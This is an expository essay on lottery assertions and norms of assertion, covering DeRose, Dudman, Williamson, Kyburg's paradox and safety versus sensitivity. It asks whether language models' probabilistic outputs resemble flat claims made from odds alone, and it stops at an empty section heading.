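# Lottery assertions and claims that language models make on statistical grounds

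## What a lottery assertion is and how a language model comes to make a claim

A lottery assertion is an unqualified statement, such as "this ticket lost", that a speaker bases only on the odds against the ticket. Philosophers use the example to work out what a speaker needs before she may state something as fact. A similar question comes up about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they calculate probabilities to produce their answers but state those answers as plain fact. Whether the two cases are alike in other ways depends on what the probabilities are about.

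### The ticket

A lottery has 20 million tickets, exactly one of which wins. The organisers have drawn the winning number but have not announced it. A ticket holder asks a friend, who knows only the size of the lottery, whether the ticket won. Nobody would object if she replied "It almost certainly lost", but if she replied "It lost", she would seem to claim more than she has grounds for. The holder could fairly ask how she knows, and she could only repeat the odds. The figures come from *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries* (DeRose 1996), which observes that even "It's quite certain that it's a loser" sounds all right, while the bare "It's a loser" does not. Yet the probability that the ticket lost is 1 − 1/20,000,000, or 0.99999995, which is higher than the probability of most things people say without a second thought.

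The friend's position is no better once the draw is over, so the problem is not that the outcome is still undecided. It also doesn't matter whether anyone is sure to win. DeRose imagines a billionaire who hands out a million numbered tickets and then draws one number from a hundred million. The chance that anybody won is 1 in 100 and the chance that a given holder won is 1 in 100 million, yet a flat "you lost" still seems out of place. Hearing the result does matter. Once the holder has heard the winning number on the radio and compared it with her own, she may say "I lost" without qualification, even though radio announcers occasionally misread numbers.

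*No norm of assertion* summarises a version by the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which the ticket has lost. The friend's statement is then true but still seems wrong to make, so the problem cannot be that it is false. Not everyone shares this reaction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, "many" people find such statements inappropriate unless the speaker has special knowledge that someone has rigged the draw.

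### Flat assertions and the norms proposed for them

A flat assertion is a claim stated without "probably", "I think" or any other qualifier. A lottery proposition is one supported only by its high probability, such as "this ticket lost" before the result is known. A lottery assertion is a flat assertion of a lottery proposition, made on the strength of the odds alone. Whether a flat assertion is a lottery assertion depends on the speaker's grounds for making it. A clerk who says "it lost" after reading the list of results makes a flat assertion but not a lottery assertion, although nobody could tell the difference from a transcript because the wording is the same.

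A norm of assertion is a rule about when one may assert something. Pagin and Marsili, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, give the usual pattern, in which a speaker may assert a proposition *p* only if *p* meets some condition. The candidate norms that matter most for the lottery set the following conditions.

- The knowledge norm: one should assert *p* only if one knows *p*.
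- The high-probability norm: one may assert *p* if *p* is probable enough on one's evidence, that is, if P(*p* | evidence) reaches some threshold *t*.
- The justification norm: one may assert *p* if one is justified in believing *p*, whether or not one knows it.

Only the knowledge norm requires the claim to be true, since nobody can know a falsehood. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, calls norms that require truth "factive" and argues that the norm people actually embrace and enforce on one another is not factive. Some philosophers instead defend a truth norm, which requires only that the claim be true. The friend's remark about a losing ticket would satisfy that norm.

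The high-probability norm permits saying that the ticket lost if the lottery is large enough. In a fair lottery with *N* tickets and one winner, each ticket loses with probability 1 − 1/*N*, which reaches the threshold *t* when *N* is at least 1/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.99 requires 100 tickets, and one of 0.999999 requires a million. So no threshold short of certainty rules out lottery assertions in general, and anyone who holds this norm needs another explanation of why they sound wrong. The knowledge norm forbids them, provided that the friend does not know the ticket lost. What the justification norm implies depends on whether odds alone can justify a belief, a question raised by Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox about what it is rational to accept.

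Philosophers also disagree about what kind of failing a breach would be. Pagin and Marsili describe proposals on which asserting well requires knowledge, but being permitted to assert requires something less. "Improper" can therefore mean either that an assertion is forbidden or only that the speaker fell short of the best. They also describe proposals on which the standard varies with context, so that it differs between a seminar room and an operating theatre.

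### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the quantity as

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. These numbers are the model's output probabilities. After "To be or not to", a model might put the highest of them on "be".

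The weights get their values from training. In the stage called pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. At each point the network assigns probabilities to the next token. A formula measures the error, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. No one enters facts one by one. The weights come to hold a good deal of information about Marie Curie because a network that puts a high probability on "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in" predicts the text better.

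A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further on examples of prompts with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, which makes the preferred kind of response more probable. This training affects manner as well as content. If the rankers prefer direct answers, the model will make more unqualified statements, regardless of what information its weights hold on the subject.

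To answer a question, the system converts it into tokens, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random with the probabilities as weights. The random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

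Suppose someone asks a model for the year of a treaty, and the model gives "1648" a probability of 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 over different years. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that each year is a single token. With plain sampling, the system will write "The treaty dates from 1648" about seven times in ten and name another year the rest of the time. The sentence may sound equally certain each time, and readers can't tell from its wording that the probability was 0.7.

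Many systems can also run a web search or open a document before answering. The system then adds the retrieved text to the model's input, and the model still generates its reply one token at a time. A passage containing the answer can greatly raise the probability of that answer.

Training a model to predict the next token does not mean that it only guesses at words. Millière and Buckner call the inference from one to the other the "redescription fallacy". It ignores the later training, which optimises the model for something other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A network could get good at predicting the next token of a chess game or a proof by any of several internal routes, and researchers have to examine a given model to find out which one it uses.

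### Three meanings of "statistically grounded"

People can mean different things when they say that a model's claims rest on statistics, and only some of those meanings suggest a comparison with a lottery ticket.

They may mean that the system draws the answer from output probabilities. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model puts nearly all the probability on "Berlin", and the system writes "Berlin". Every answer a language model generates is drawn this way, including one it takes from an official document found by a search. Knowing this also tells us little about how well supported the answer is. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out that the probability a model assigns to a sentence is not simply its confidence in what the sentence says, since most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. They propose comparing a claim's probability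 with those of its alternatives, such as "Berlin" with "Hamburg".

They may mean that the model learned the claim from how often texts make it. A model says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw because a great many texts about her say so. This is a recalled answer, meaning one that depends on what the training text said about that particular subject. Different texts about Curie would have produced a different answer. The frequencies here are of reports about one woman, and they can mislead when the reports share a mistake. For example, many people quote "Play it again, Sam" as a line from *Casablanca*, though nobody says it in the film, and a model could easily learn the error from them.

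Or they may mean that the answer about one member of a group comes from a base rate, which is how common a feature is in that group. Suppose a user asks where a dentist named Kowalczyk was born, and the training text contained nothing about him. A model may still produce "He was born in Poland", because most people with such surnames in its training text were born there. This base-rate answer depends on frequencies among other people and on nothing about the dentist except his name.

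The model's claim about the dentist seems much like the friend's claim about the lottery ticket. The friend has information about how tickets in such a draw turn out but none about this one, just as the model has information about people with Polish surnames but none about this man. Curie's case is different because the model has information about Curie herself, though that too is a matter of frequencies. The comparison applies a philosopher's example to models, which DeRose's 1996 paper could not have done. Fierro and colleagues come closest when they suggest that telling factual recall from guessing inside a model would bear on whether the model knows something, but they are concerned with definitions of knowledge and do not discuss lotteries or what a model may properly state.

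The meanings are easy to confuse because they overlap. A base-rate answer also comes from output probabilities, and the model also learned the base rate from text. A model could assign 0.95 to "Warsaw" for Curie and 0.95 to "Poland" for the dentist, so the probability alone doesn't distinguish the cases. Showing that a model's claims are like lottery assertions therefore requires establishing what the probabilities depend on in the case at hand, not just that the system draws its words from a probability distribution. Whether a model's flat claims are improper when true can depend on which meaning is used, so the question has no clear answer until one is chosen.

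### Whether models assert at all

A language model's output can be a lottery assertion only if it is an assertion, and a number of philosophers deny that it is. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly to be true or informative, and the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it when it goes wrong. The outputs of a model that has only been pretrained lack a descriptive function. Further training for correctness, or for sticking to sources, may give them one, but the model still cannot be sanctioned.

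Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three conditions for sanctioning on this view: others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Current chatbots fail the last condition, because nothing seems to be in their interest or against it. Butlin and Viebahn compare them to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report a wrong reading. The thermometer responds to criticism, in a way, but nobody would say the users had punished it.

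Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also concludes that chatbots do not assert, but his argument is based on respect. He takes assertion to be the distinctive way people pass on knowledge by giving their word, and holds that it requires a speaker who cares about getting things right for the listener. Listeners owe that kind of respect in return. We owe a friend an apology if we walk away while they are speaking, but we owe a chatbot nothing if we close its browser tab. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no such respect to reciprocate and therefore did not assert. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that without the right intentions behind them, the words do not even have a literal meaning.

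On the other side, Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots defend their statements when challenged and often withdraw them when corrected, and that complaints about "hallucination" presuppose that some outputs present things as facts while others, such as short stories, do not. They take the middle position that chatbots are "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day and is beginning to assert but does not yet fully do so. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), suspect that a less human-centred notion of assertion could apply to machines, but they do not develop one.

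The denials weaken the comparison with lotteries less than they first appear to. Almotahari uses "assertion" in a technical sense and accepts that there is a looser, everyday one. He also allows that a model might pass on knowledge as a reliable clock or an animal's signal does. Even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't settle how good an unhedged output has to be before anyone should rely on it. A ticket-holder who reads "your ticket lost" on a screen and throws the ticket away has the same complaint about the grounds of that sentence whether or not a philosopher would call it an assertion. Pagin and Marsili also describe the view that the rule for assertion is one instance of a wider rule about what to treat as a reason for action. That view supports the same conclusion, since the wider rule would cover the ticket-holder's reliance on the screen.

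We can therefore ask, without using the disputed word, what standard an unhedged output should meet when a system offers it as an answer. Some of the proposed norms are easier to apply to language models than others. A high-probability standard requires only a probability, a threshold, and a decision about whose evidence counts. To apply a knowledge standard, we have to say who must know the claim, and it is not obvious whether that should be the model, the company that deploys it, or the reader who is meant to learn from the answer.

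## The case that only knowledge licenses a flat assertion

The lottery argument for the knowledge norm moves in five steps from the odds on a ticket to a rule about what anyone may state as fact.

1. By adding tickets to a fair lottery, one can bring the probability that a given ticket lost as near to 1 as one likes.
2. However near to 1 the probability comes, it remains improper to say flatly "that ticket lost" on the strength of the odds alone.
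3. So no probability short of 1 is enough to license a flat assertion.
4. A speaker who has only the odds does not know that the ticket lost.
5. Her lack of knowledge best explains why she should not say that it lost. So one should assert only what one knows.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic at the start of the argument. The other steps depend on judgements about what people may say and what they know. The conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if someone finds a better explanation.

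### Dudman's test

In *Probability and Assertion*, Dudman used the lottery to argue against a view then popular among philosophers, that people can assert whatever seems highly probable to them. He chose a big lottery because the probability that a ticket will lose falls just short of certainty and everyone can see what it is. Dudman reports that he does not react as the view predicts. He agrees that his ticket probably won't win but disagrees that it won't, since he would not have bought it unless he thought it might. After the draw, but before he learns the result, he prefers "My ticket may have won" to "My ticket didn't win".

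He thinks that once a speaker's reasoning comes down to "mere" probability, any uncertainty at all prevents the assertion, however good the odds. She has admitted that the ticket might have won, and by saying "it lost" she would treat that possibility as if it did not exist.

Dudman also considers a simpler argument, which he finds persuasive but inconclusive. Someone can say that Booth almost certainly shot Lincoln and still refuse to say that Booth shot Lincoln. A defender of the high-probability norm can answer that the probability is high enough for the first statement but too low for the second. That answer fails for a large enough lottery, where the probability that a ticket will lose can exceed any threshold short of certainty.

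Anthony Appiah, who defended a probability norm, had devised a similar case in which someone blindfolded picks a ball from an unknown urn. Urn B holds a great many white balls and one black ball. Dudman asked people whether they would accept "If the ball is from urn B, it is white". They all refused, though they accepted that it would "almost certainly" be white, and they insisted that doubling the white balls would make no difference. He does not say how many people he asked.

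Appiah objects that quantum theory gives a tiny probability to the sun's not rising tomorrow, and to the failure of many other ordinary predictions. If a probability below 1 were enough to prevent assertion, people could say very little about the world. Dudman replies that a speaker can make a claim that is less than certain without reasoning from probability. A person who says "The sun will rise tomorrow" need not have thought about probability or certainty at all, whatever figure a physicist would give. He adds that everyone may be wrong about anything, but that nobody could put a number on this general liability to error.

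The reply protects ordinary claims by making whether a claim can properly be asserted depend on how the speaker reached it as well as on how uncertain it is, so Dudman's argument now requires that probabilistic reasoning is what makes an assertion improper. He does not go as far as the knowledge norm. He warns against introducing words like "belief" and "knowledge" too early, and he mocks Appiah for explaining the lottery by saying that knowledge is what matters for assertion, since that abandons the probability norm Appiah had set out to defend. Dudman's argument supports the claim that high probability is not enough, but it leaves open what else a speaker needs.

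### The newspaper score

A defender of a probability norm could set the threshold at exactly 1, so that nobody could say "it lost" of a lottery ticket from the odds alone. DeRose has an example that counts against this threshold and every lower one. A man's only source for last night's basketball is his morning paper, which gives the score as Knicks 83, Bulls 95. The paper has occasionally printed a score the wrong way round. When someone asks him whether the Bulls won, he can simply say yes, although the paper is more likely to be wrong than a ticket in a lottery of 20 million is to have won.

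Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the newspaper reverses one score in 10,000. Given its report, the probability that the Bulls won is 0.9999. The probability that the ticket lost is 0.99999995, so the newspaper reader is 2,000 times as likely to be wrong as the ticket holder's friend. A probability threshold of 0.9999 or lower permits both statements, a threshold between the two figures permits only the friend's, and a threshold higher than both permits neither. People accept the reader's statement and object to the friend's, but no threshold gives that result. Someone could insist that the score has a probability of 1 for the reader because he knows it, but then the statement would be permitted because of his knowledge, and the probability would only reflect that knowledge.

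This argument is stronger than Dudman's because it does not depend on what people would say about lotteries of every size. It also counts against Dudman's diagnosis. DeRose points out that the newspaper reader may well remember the old misprints, think that the paper is very probably right, and still answer "Yes, they won". He may even do so after a colleague has reminded him that papers make mistakes and that his grounds are only probabilistic. So Dudman could not explain every such answer by saying that the reader thinks "The paper says they won, so they won" and never considers the odds. Nor does leaving probability out of one's thoughts make it acceptable to say flatly that the ticket lost, because "It's a lottery ticket, so it lost" is no better a reason than the odds.

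The same examples count against the epistemologist Stewart Cohen's proposal that people deny knowledge in the lottery because statistical reasons draw attention to the chance of error. In the conversation about misprints, everyone is thinking about the chance of error, and the reader still seems to know who won. DeRose relies here on his own sense of what sounds right, and he allows that a determined sceptic could push the reader back to "probably". He thinks a sceptic could do the same to someone who claims to have hands.

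### Whether the ticket holder's friend knows

The lottery argument works only if the friend does not know that the ticket lost. Most philosophers find this obvious, but *Knowledge and Lotteries* (Hawthorne 2004) also discusses an argument for it, based on parity between tickets. Suppose that ticket 1,000 has won a lottery of 1,000 tickets, and that the odds allow the friend to know that ticket 1 lost. Her grounds are just as good for tickets 2 to 999, so she knows that each of those lost too. Putting these together, she knows that none of the first 999 tickets won. She also knows that one ticket did win, so she can work out that it was ticket 1,000. But the probability of that on her evidence is only 1 in 1,000, and the same reasoning would have led her to ticket 417 if she had left that one out instead. Nobody can discover the winner this way, so she did not know that ticket 1 lost.

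The argument assumes that people can extend their knowledge by deduction from several things they know at once, a principle called multi-premise closure. Benton, in *Lotteries and Prefaces*, accepts that the principle supports the usual verdict on lotteries, but he describes a second case in which it causes trouble. A writer has carefully researched each claim in a long work of non-fiction and seems to know many of them individually, but she admits in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. If it makes 1,000 claims, each with an independent probability of 0.999, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. If she knew each claim, then by closure she would know that the whole book is correct. Few people would say that she knows that, but few would conclude that she knows nothing in the book. Benton separates the cases by arguing that doubt about the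 book arises only when one considers its claims together, whereas doubt about the lottery arises with the first ticket.

Denying that the friend knows also creates a problem, which is the subject of Hawthorne's book. People think they know ordinary things that entail lottery results. A man of modest means says he knows that he won't be able to afford an African safari next year. If that is true, he will not win a large lottery prize in the meantime. So either he can know before the draw that he won't win, or he does not know that he won't be able to afford the safari. If he does not know it, the knowledge norm forbids him to say it, and would forbid many other everyday statements for the same reason.

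Contextualists try to avoid the choice by holding that the standard for "know" varies with the conversation, as the standard for "tall" does. On this view, "He knows he can't afford it" can be true in an ordinary conversation and false once somebody mentions lotteries. In Hawthorne's objection, as Benton reports it, a man called Joe knows that none of a large number of his friends can afford a safari this year. Unknown to the people discussing Joe, those friends hold all but one of the tickets in a lottery, and the remaining ticket happens to win. Nobody in the conversation is thinking about lotteries, so by the contextualist's standard they can truly say that Joe "knows" each friend can't afford the trip. If Joe infers that none of his friends will win the lottery, they would also have to say that he "knows" this, although it was overwhelmingly likely that one of them would win. The contextualist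 can answer that the standard rises at some point in Joe's reasoning, but it has to rise very readily for that to work.

### Sensitivity

Parity gives a reason to think that the friend does not know, but it does not explain what she lacks that the newspaper reader has. DeRose's answer is sensitivity, which a belief has if the believer would not hold it if it were false. The friend would believe that the ticket lost even if it had won, because nothing about the result has reached her. If the Bulls had lost, though, the paper would have reported it and the reader would now believe it. DeRose proposes that people tend to deny that someone knows something when they see that the person would believe it even if it were false.

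Sensitivity also explains why the ticket holder may say that she lost once she has heard the winning number on the radio, even though announcers can make mistakes. If her ticket had won, she would have heard her own number and would not believe that she had lost.

DeRose uses sensitivity only to explain why the friend *seems* not to know, and deliberately leaves aside whether she does. He does not define knowledge by it, and he rejects the analyses of knowledge that Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick built from conditions of this kind. The lottery argument, however, requires that the friend really does not know. If she did, the knowledge norm would permit her to say "it lost", and its defenders could not use it to explain what is wrong with her saying so.

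DeRose defends his account by looking for counterexamples to the alternatives. Many people would explain the lottery by saying that somebody has to win, and Dudman himself asks "why not me?" But the billionaire's lottery, with a hundred possible numbers for every ticket, will probably have no winner, and a ticket holder still seems not to know that she lost. This is also a difficulty for David Lewis, whose theory says that one may not ignore a possibility that strikingly resembles what actually happened. When one ticket wins, any other ticket's winning would resemble that, so nobody may ignore it. As Benton observes, this explanation fails when no ticket wins. Lewis could reply that there is still a winning *number*, so DeRose removes that too. He imagines a machine with one ball for each ticket and a 0.99 chance of picking up no ball. Most likely there will be neither a winner nor a winning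 number, and the holder still seems not to know that she will lose.

DeRose asks the reader to imagine that one copy of the Houston telephone directory has a single letter "f" printed in different ink. Nobody cares which copy it is, yet the owner of a directory still seems not to know that hers is an ordinary copy. The example counts against those who think a ticket holder seems not to know she has a losing ticket because the prize is large, or because the chance of winning is the whole point of a lottery.

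Gilbert Harman's earlier explanation was closer to DeRose's own. Harman said that the newspaper reader can infer that the Bulls won because their winning best explains the report, whereas the ticket's losing explains nothing in the friend's evidence. DeRose agrees that the game and the report are causally connected, and that sensitivity depends on this connection. But he thinks Harman's version is too narrow, because a man who reads in his own paper that the Bulls won can know that his neighbour's copy also reports it, even though the neighbour's copy does not explain the report in his own.

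### The newspaper lottery

DeRose then describes a newspaper version of the lottery. A paper announces a new printing procedure that will make its sports scores more accurate overall but will also reverse every score in one copy of each edition. The distributors have no easy way to find that copy. Each edition has more than a million copies. Every reader now knows that one copy is wrong and that there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that it is theirs.

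DeRose thinks that almost no reader would stop saying that the Bulls won, although the analogy with the ticket implies that they should. The procedure makes the paper more reliable, so readers who were willing to report its scores before have no obvious reason to start hedging. The case raises another difficulty for Dudman, who had said that one can't put a figure on ordinary fallibility, because here the figure is available to everyone and the flat assertion still seems proper.

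Sensitivity explains this by separating two of the reader's beliefs. His belief that the Bulls won is sensitive. If they had lost, nearly every copy would have said so, presumably including his, and he would not believe that they won. His belief that his copy is not the faulty one is insensitive, because a faulty copy would look just like the rest and he would still think it was fine. So he seems to know the score but doesn't seem to know that his copy is good, and only his belief about the copy is like the friend's belief about the ticket.

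A similar pair of beliefs can arise with an ordinary lottery. Suppose a woman owes a friend more than she could repay this year unless she has won this week's draw. If the friend asks whether she will be able to repay it this year, she can simply say no, but she can't simply say that she hasn't won the lottery. On this account, how a belief depends on the facts determines whether someone can assert it flatly, so a person may be able to assert one belief flatly and not another on the same evidence.

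### Safety, and the difficulties of both accounts

The main alternative to sensitivity is safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Ebert et al. (2018) note that epistemologists often use the lottery to test proposed conditions on knowledge, including safety and sensitivity. On the safety account, the friend lacks knowledge because the ticket could easily have won. A win was improbable, but very little would have had to be different for it to happen, perhaps only which ball rolled into the tube.

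Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that safety is modal rather than probabilistic. It depends on what could easily have happened, not on how likely that was. In the preface case, if each of the author's 1,000 claims is true in every situation that could easily have come about, then their conjunction is also true in all of those situations. Small probabilities of error add up across the claims, but the conjunction is still safe, so the author may know that her whole book is correct even though the probability of that is about 0.37. Williamson accepts that, in extreme cases, people know things that are objectively improbable. He can therefore keep multi-premise closure, and with it the parity argument about tickets.

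Sensitivity does not combine so easily with closure. In the newspaper lottery, it implies that the reader knows the Bulls won but does not know that his copy is a good one. DeRose admits that it is hard to accept both claims together, and that a sceptic could argue from the reader's ignorance about his copy that he does not know the Bulls won either. DeRose responds with a contextualist theory of "know", which has to deal with cases like Joe's.

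Ordinary predictions and inferences are a further problem for sensitivity. Suppose a woman boiled a kettle last night, switched it off and went to bed. In the morning, before entering the kitchen, she says that the water is cold. She seems to know this, but if by some fluke the water were still hot, she would still believe it was cold. One exception does not refute DeRose, since he claims only that people *tend* to deny knowledge in such cases. But he then has to explain why the tendency holds for the ticket and not for the kettle.

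Safety handles the kettle case well, because the water could not easily have stayed hot. The newspaper lottery is harder. The reader could easily have picked up the faulty copy, just as the ticket could easily have won, and he would then have falsely believed that the Knicks won. If safety requires that reading the paper could not easily have led him to any false belief, his belief is not safe, and defenders of safety have to deny that he knows the result. If safety requires only that this particular belief could not easily have been false, his belief is safe as long as the Bulls could not easily have lost, but it seems odd that his knowledge of the result should depend on how close the game was.

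A lack of safety also cannot fully explain what is wrong with the friend's position. Suppose the organisers have secretly fixed the draw so that this ticket could not win, and she, unaware of this, reasons from the odds as before. Her belief is now safe, but she seems to know no more than she did. Sensitivity gives the expected answer here, since she would still have believed that the ticket lost if it had somehow won.

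A version of Appiah's question about the sun also arises here. If an event with a 1 in 20 million chance could easily have happened, why couldn't a quantum event easily have kept some ordinary prediction from coming true? If every event with a small chance could easily have happened, people would know very little about the world. Defenders of safety who exclude such quantum events need a reason other than probability to still count a winning ticket as something that could easily have happened. A natural reason is that only a small change would have been needed for the ticket to win, but they then have to say how to measure the size of a change without relying on what they already think people know.

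### From the lack of knowledge to a norm

Even if the friend does not know that the ticket lost, it takes a further argument to show that this is why she should not say so. Timothy Williamson gave the best-known one, first in a 1996 article and then in chapter 11 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards the knowledge norm as part of what makes an act an assertion, just as the rules of chess make a game chess. Someone who asserts what she does not know is like someone who gives an order without the authority to do so. This fits the ticket holder's natural complaint that her friend was in no position to tell her the ticket had lost.

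The rival that Williamson took most seriously was the truth norm, which the friend satisfies whenever the ticket did lose. A defender could add that anyone who aims to say only true things needs evidence, and that the friend has too little. But the odds are about the strongest evidence one could have that the ticket lost, and much stronger than a line in a newspaper. It is hard to see how a requirement derived from truth alone could rule out the friend's assertion and allow the newspaper reader's. The knowledge norm distinguishes the two, provided that the newspaper reader knows and the friend does not. Defenders of the truth norm have tried to explain the difference through what listeners infer from a remark, without making knowledge a requirement.

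The knowledge norm has support beyond the lottery. *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (Hinchman 2013) pairs the lottery with Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed how absurd it is to say things like "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". The sentence could well be true. A natural explanation of the absurdity is that the speaker presents herself as knowing in the first half and denies knowing in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds several observations about ordinary conversation. People challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", and the speaker can't fairly reply that she never claimed to know. Someone who cannot answer the question "Is John in his office?" says "I don't know", although nobody asked about her knowledge. "Do you know whether he's in?" and "Is he in?" work equally well as requests for the same information,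 while "Are you certain that he's in?" is a strange way to begin. A norm requiring certainty would also rule out lottery assertions, but this last contrast is a reason to prefer the knowledge norm.

These observations are more direct evidence that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert than that they break a rule when they don't know it. Williamson connects the two by saying that people who take part in a practice with a rule represent themselves as following it. Under the knowledge norm, the newspaper reader who happens to get the faulty copy should not have said that the Knicks won, because it is false and so he does not know it. Defenders of the norm reply that he broke the rule but has a good excuse, since he reasonably took himself to know. Critics think this multiplies the senses of "proper" to save the theory.

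Even some philosophers who agree that lottery assertions are improper dispute the final step of the lottery argument. McKinnon (2013), in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Irrelevant Alternatives*, criticises Williamson's analysis and offers an explanation based on which alternatives to a claim are relevant. It is meant to rule out "My ticket lost" while permitting fallible statements such as "My car is in the driveway". Another challenge comes from philosophers who, as Ebert et al. report, hold that odds alone do not justify even believing that a ticket lost. If they are right, the friend breaks the justification norm as well as the knowledge norm, so the lottery gives no reason to prefer one norm to the other.

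## Standards weaker than knowledge, and how they explain the lottery

Philosophers who reject the knowledge norm still have to explain why "your ticket lost" sounds wrong when the speaker has only the odds to go on. Some think she should not say it because she lacks justification. Others think the problem is what her listener will take her to mean, and a few doubt that much is wrong with the statement.

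### Justification norms

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that people sometimes assert what they do not know without deserving criticism. She proposes that one should assert *p* only if it is reasonable for one to believe *p*, whether or not one actually does. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, describes a hypochondriac who can't bring himself to believe that he is free of flu, despite several negative tests and his doctor's assurance. If he tells his family "I don't have flu", he doesn't know it, because he doesn't believe it, but Lackey's norm permits him to say it. Igor Douven proposed a similar norm in 2006, that one should assert only what is rationally credible to one. Kvanvig (2009), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, also holds that any epistemic limits on assertion concern justification rather than knowledge.

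Justification norms differ most clearly from the knowledge norm when a claim is reasonable but false. Someone who repeats a newspaper's misprint in good faith needs an excuse under the knowledge norm, but has broken no rule under a justification norm. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, prefer the justification account because it is simpler. A practice with a stricter rule also needs conventions about excuses, and its participants must judge how serious each breach is. *Reasonable Assertions*, McKinnon's doctoral thesis, adds that defenders of norms requiring truth confuse the goal of a practice with its norm. A doctor, for example, aims to cure her patients, but nobody blames her when a well-chosen treatment fails.

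The appeal to simplicity is not very strong, since people need the idea of an excuse anyway. A driver whose speedometer reads low may break the speed limit blamelessly, and nobody concludes that the real limit is whatever speed drivers reasonably believe to be legal. But the lottery argument was supposed to show that the stricter rule exists, and it can do that only if the weaker rule gets the lottery wrong. That depends on whether the odds justify the friend in believing that the ticket lost.

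Moore's paradox gives defenders of justification norms a reason to say that the odds alone don't justify believing that a lottery ticket lost. Hill and Schechter explain the oddity of "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" without a knowledge norm. Someone fully justified in believing that dogs bark could hardly also be justified in believing that he doesn't know it. He would need reason to think that he doesn't believe it, that it is false, that his grounds are poor, or that some accident has disconnected his grounds from the truth, and nearly any such reason would weaken his justification for believing that dogs bark. Kvanvig reaches a similar result from the principle that someone who is justified in believing *p*, and knows that he believes it, is justified in believing that he knows *p*.

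The lottery is a difficult case for this explanation. If the odds justify the friend in believing that the ticket lost, and she also sees that odds don't give knowledge, she is justified in believing both halves of "It lost, but I don't know that it did". A justification norm would then let her assert the whole sentence. J. N. Williams accepts a result of this kind in *Assertion and Its Many Norms*. He thinks a ticket holder can properly say that her ticket won't win, that she is convinced of it, and that "one never knows". Hill and Schechter avoid the result by holding that the odds do give knowledge. Anyone who finds both positions implausible has to deny that odds alone justify the belief.

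### Kyburg's paradox

Henry Kyburg's 1961 lottery paradox gives another reason to deny it. Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* presents the paradox as a conflict between three principles that all look harmless.

- The Lockean thesis: it is rational to believe a claim outright if and only if it is rational to believe it to a degree above some threshold *t*, which is close to 1 but below it.
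- The conjunction principle: if it is rational to believe *A* and rational to believe *B*, it is rational to believe *A and B*.
- The no-contradictions principle: it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

Let *t* be 0.99, and take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 0.999, so by the Lockean thesis it is rational to believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. By repeated use of the conjunction principle, it is rational to believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But it is certain that one will win, so it is rational to believe that too. Conjoining these two beliefs gives a contradiction, which by the last principle nobody can rationally believe. The same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

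Hawthorne's parity argument used the same steps to show that the friend does not *know* the ticket lost. Kyburg's paradox concerns rational belief, so replacing knowledge with justification does not avoid it.

Kyburg himself gave up the conjunction principle, and so do Hill and Schechter. They point out that risks add up, so two claims that each have a probability of 0.9 may have a probability of only 0.8 together. They think the principle seems obvious because people usually think of short arguments from very secure premises. If two premises each have a probability of 0.98, a conclusion that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.96, and the loss is too small for people to notice.

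Many philosophers would rather give up the Lockean thesis, because people combine their beliefs whenever they reason, and it is hard to see what outright belief would be for if they couldn't. The evidence is the same for every ticket, so if it is rational to believe that one ticket will lose, it is rational to believe the same of every other. To keep the other two principles, these philosophers conclude that it is not rational to believe it of any. The friend should be extremely confident that the ticket lost but should not believe it outright. This also fits the familiar question of why people buy tickets if they really believe they will lose. J. N. Williams replies that they may be paying for the slim chance that a justified conviction turns out to be false, which can be a good purchase if the ticket is cheap and the prize large.

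Some proposals keep high probability as the test but make an exception for lotteries. Douven and Timothy Williamson, who disagree about assertion, argued together against several of these proposals and claimed that their argument also works against a much wider class of them. *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?* disputes the wider claim, but credits them with precisely describing one class of claims that it is not rational to accept, namely lottery propositions where every ticket has the same chance. Even a precise exception would not explain why the newspaper reader's less probable belief is justified. To explain that, a justification norm needs an account of what evidence does besides raising probabilities.

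### Normic support

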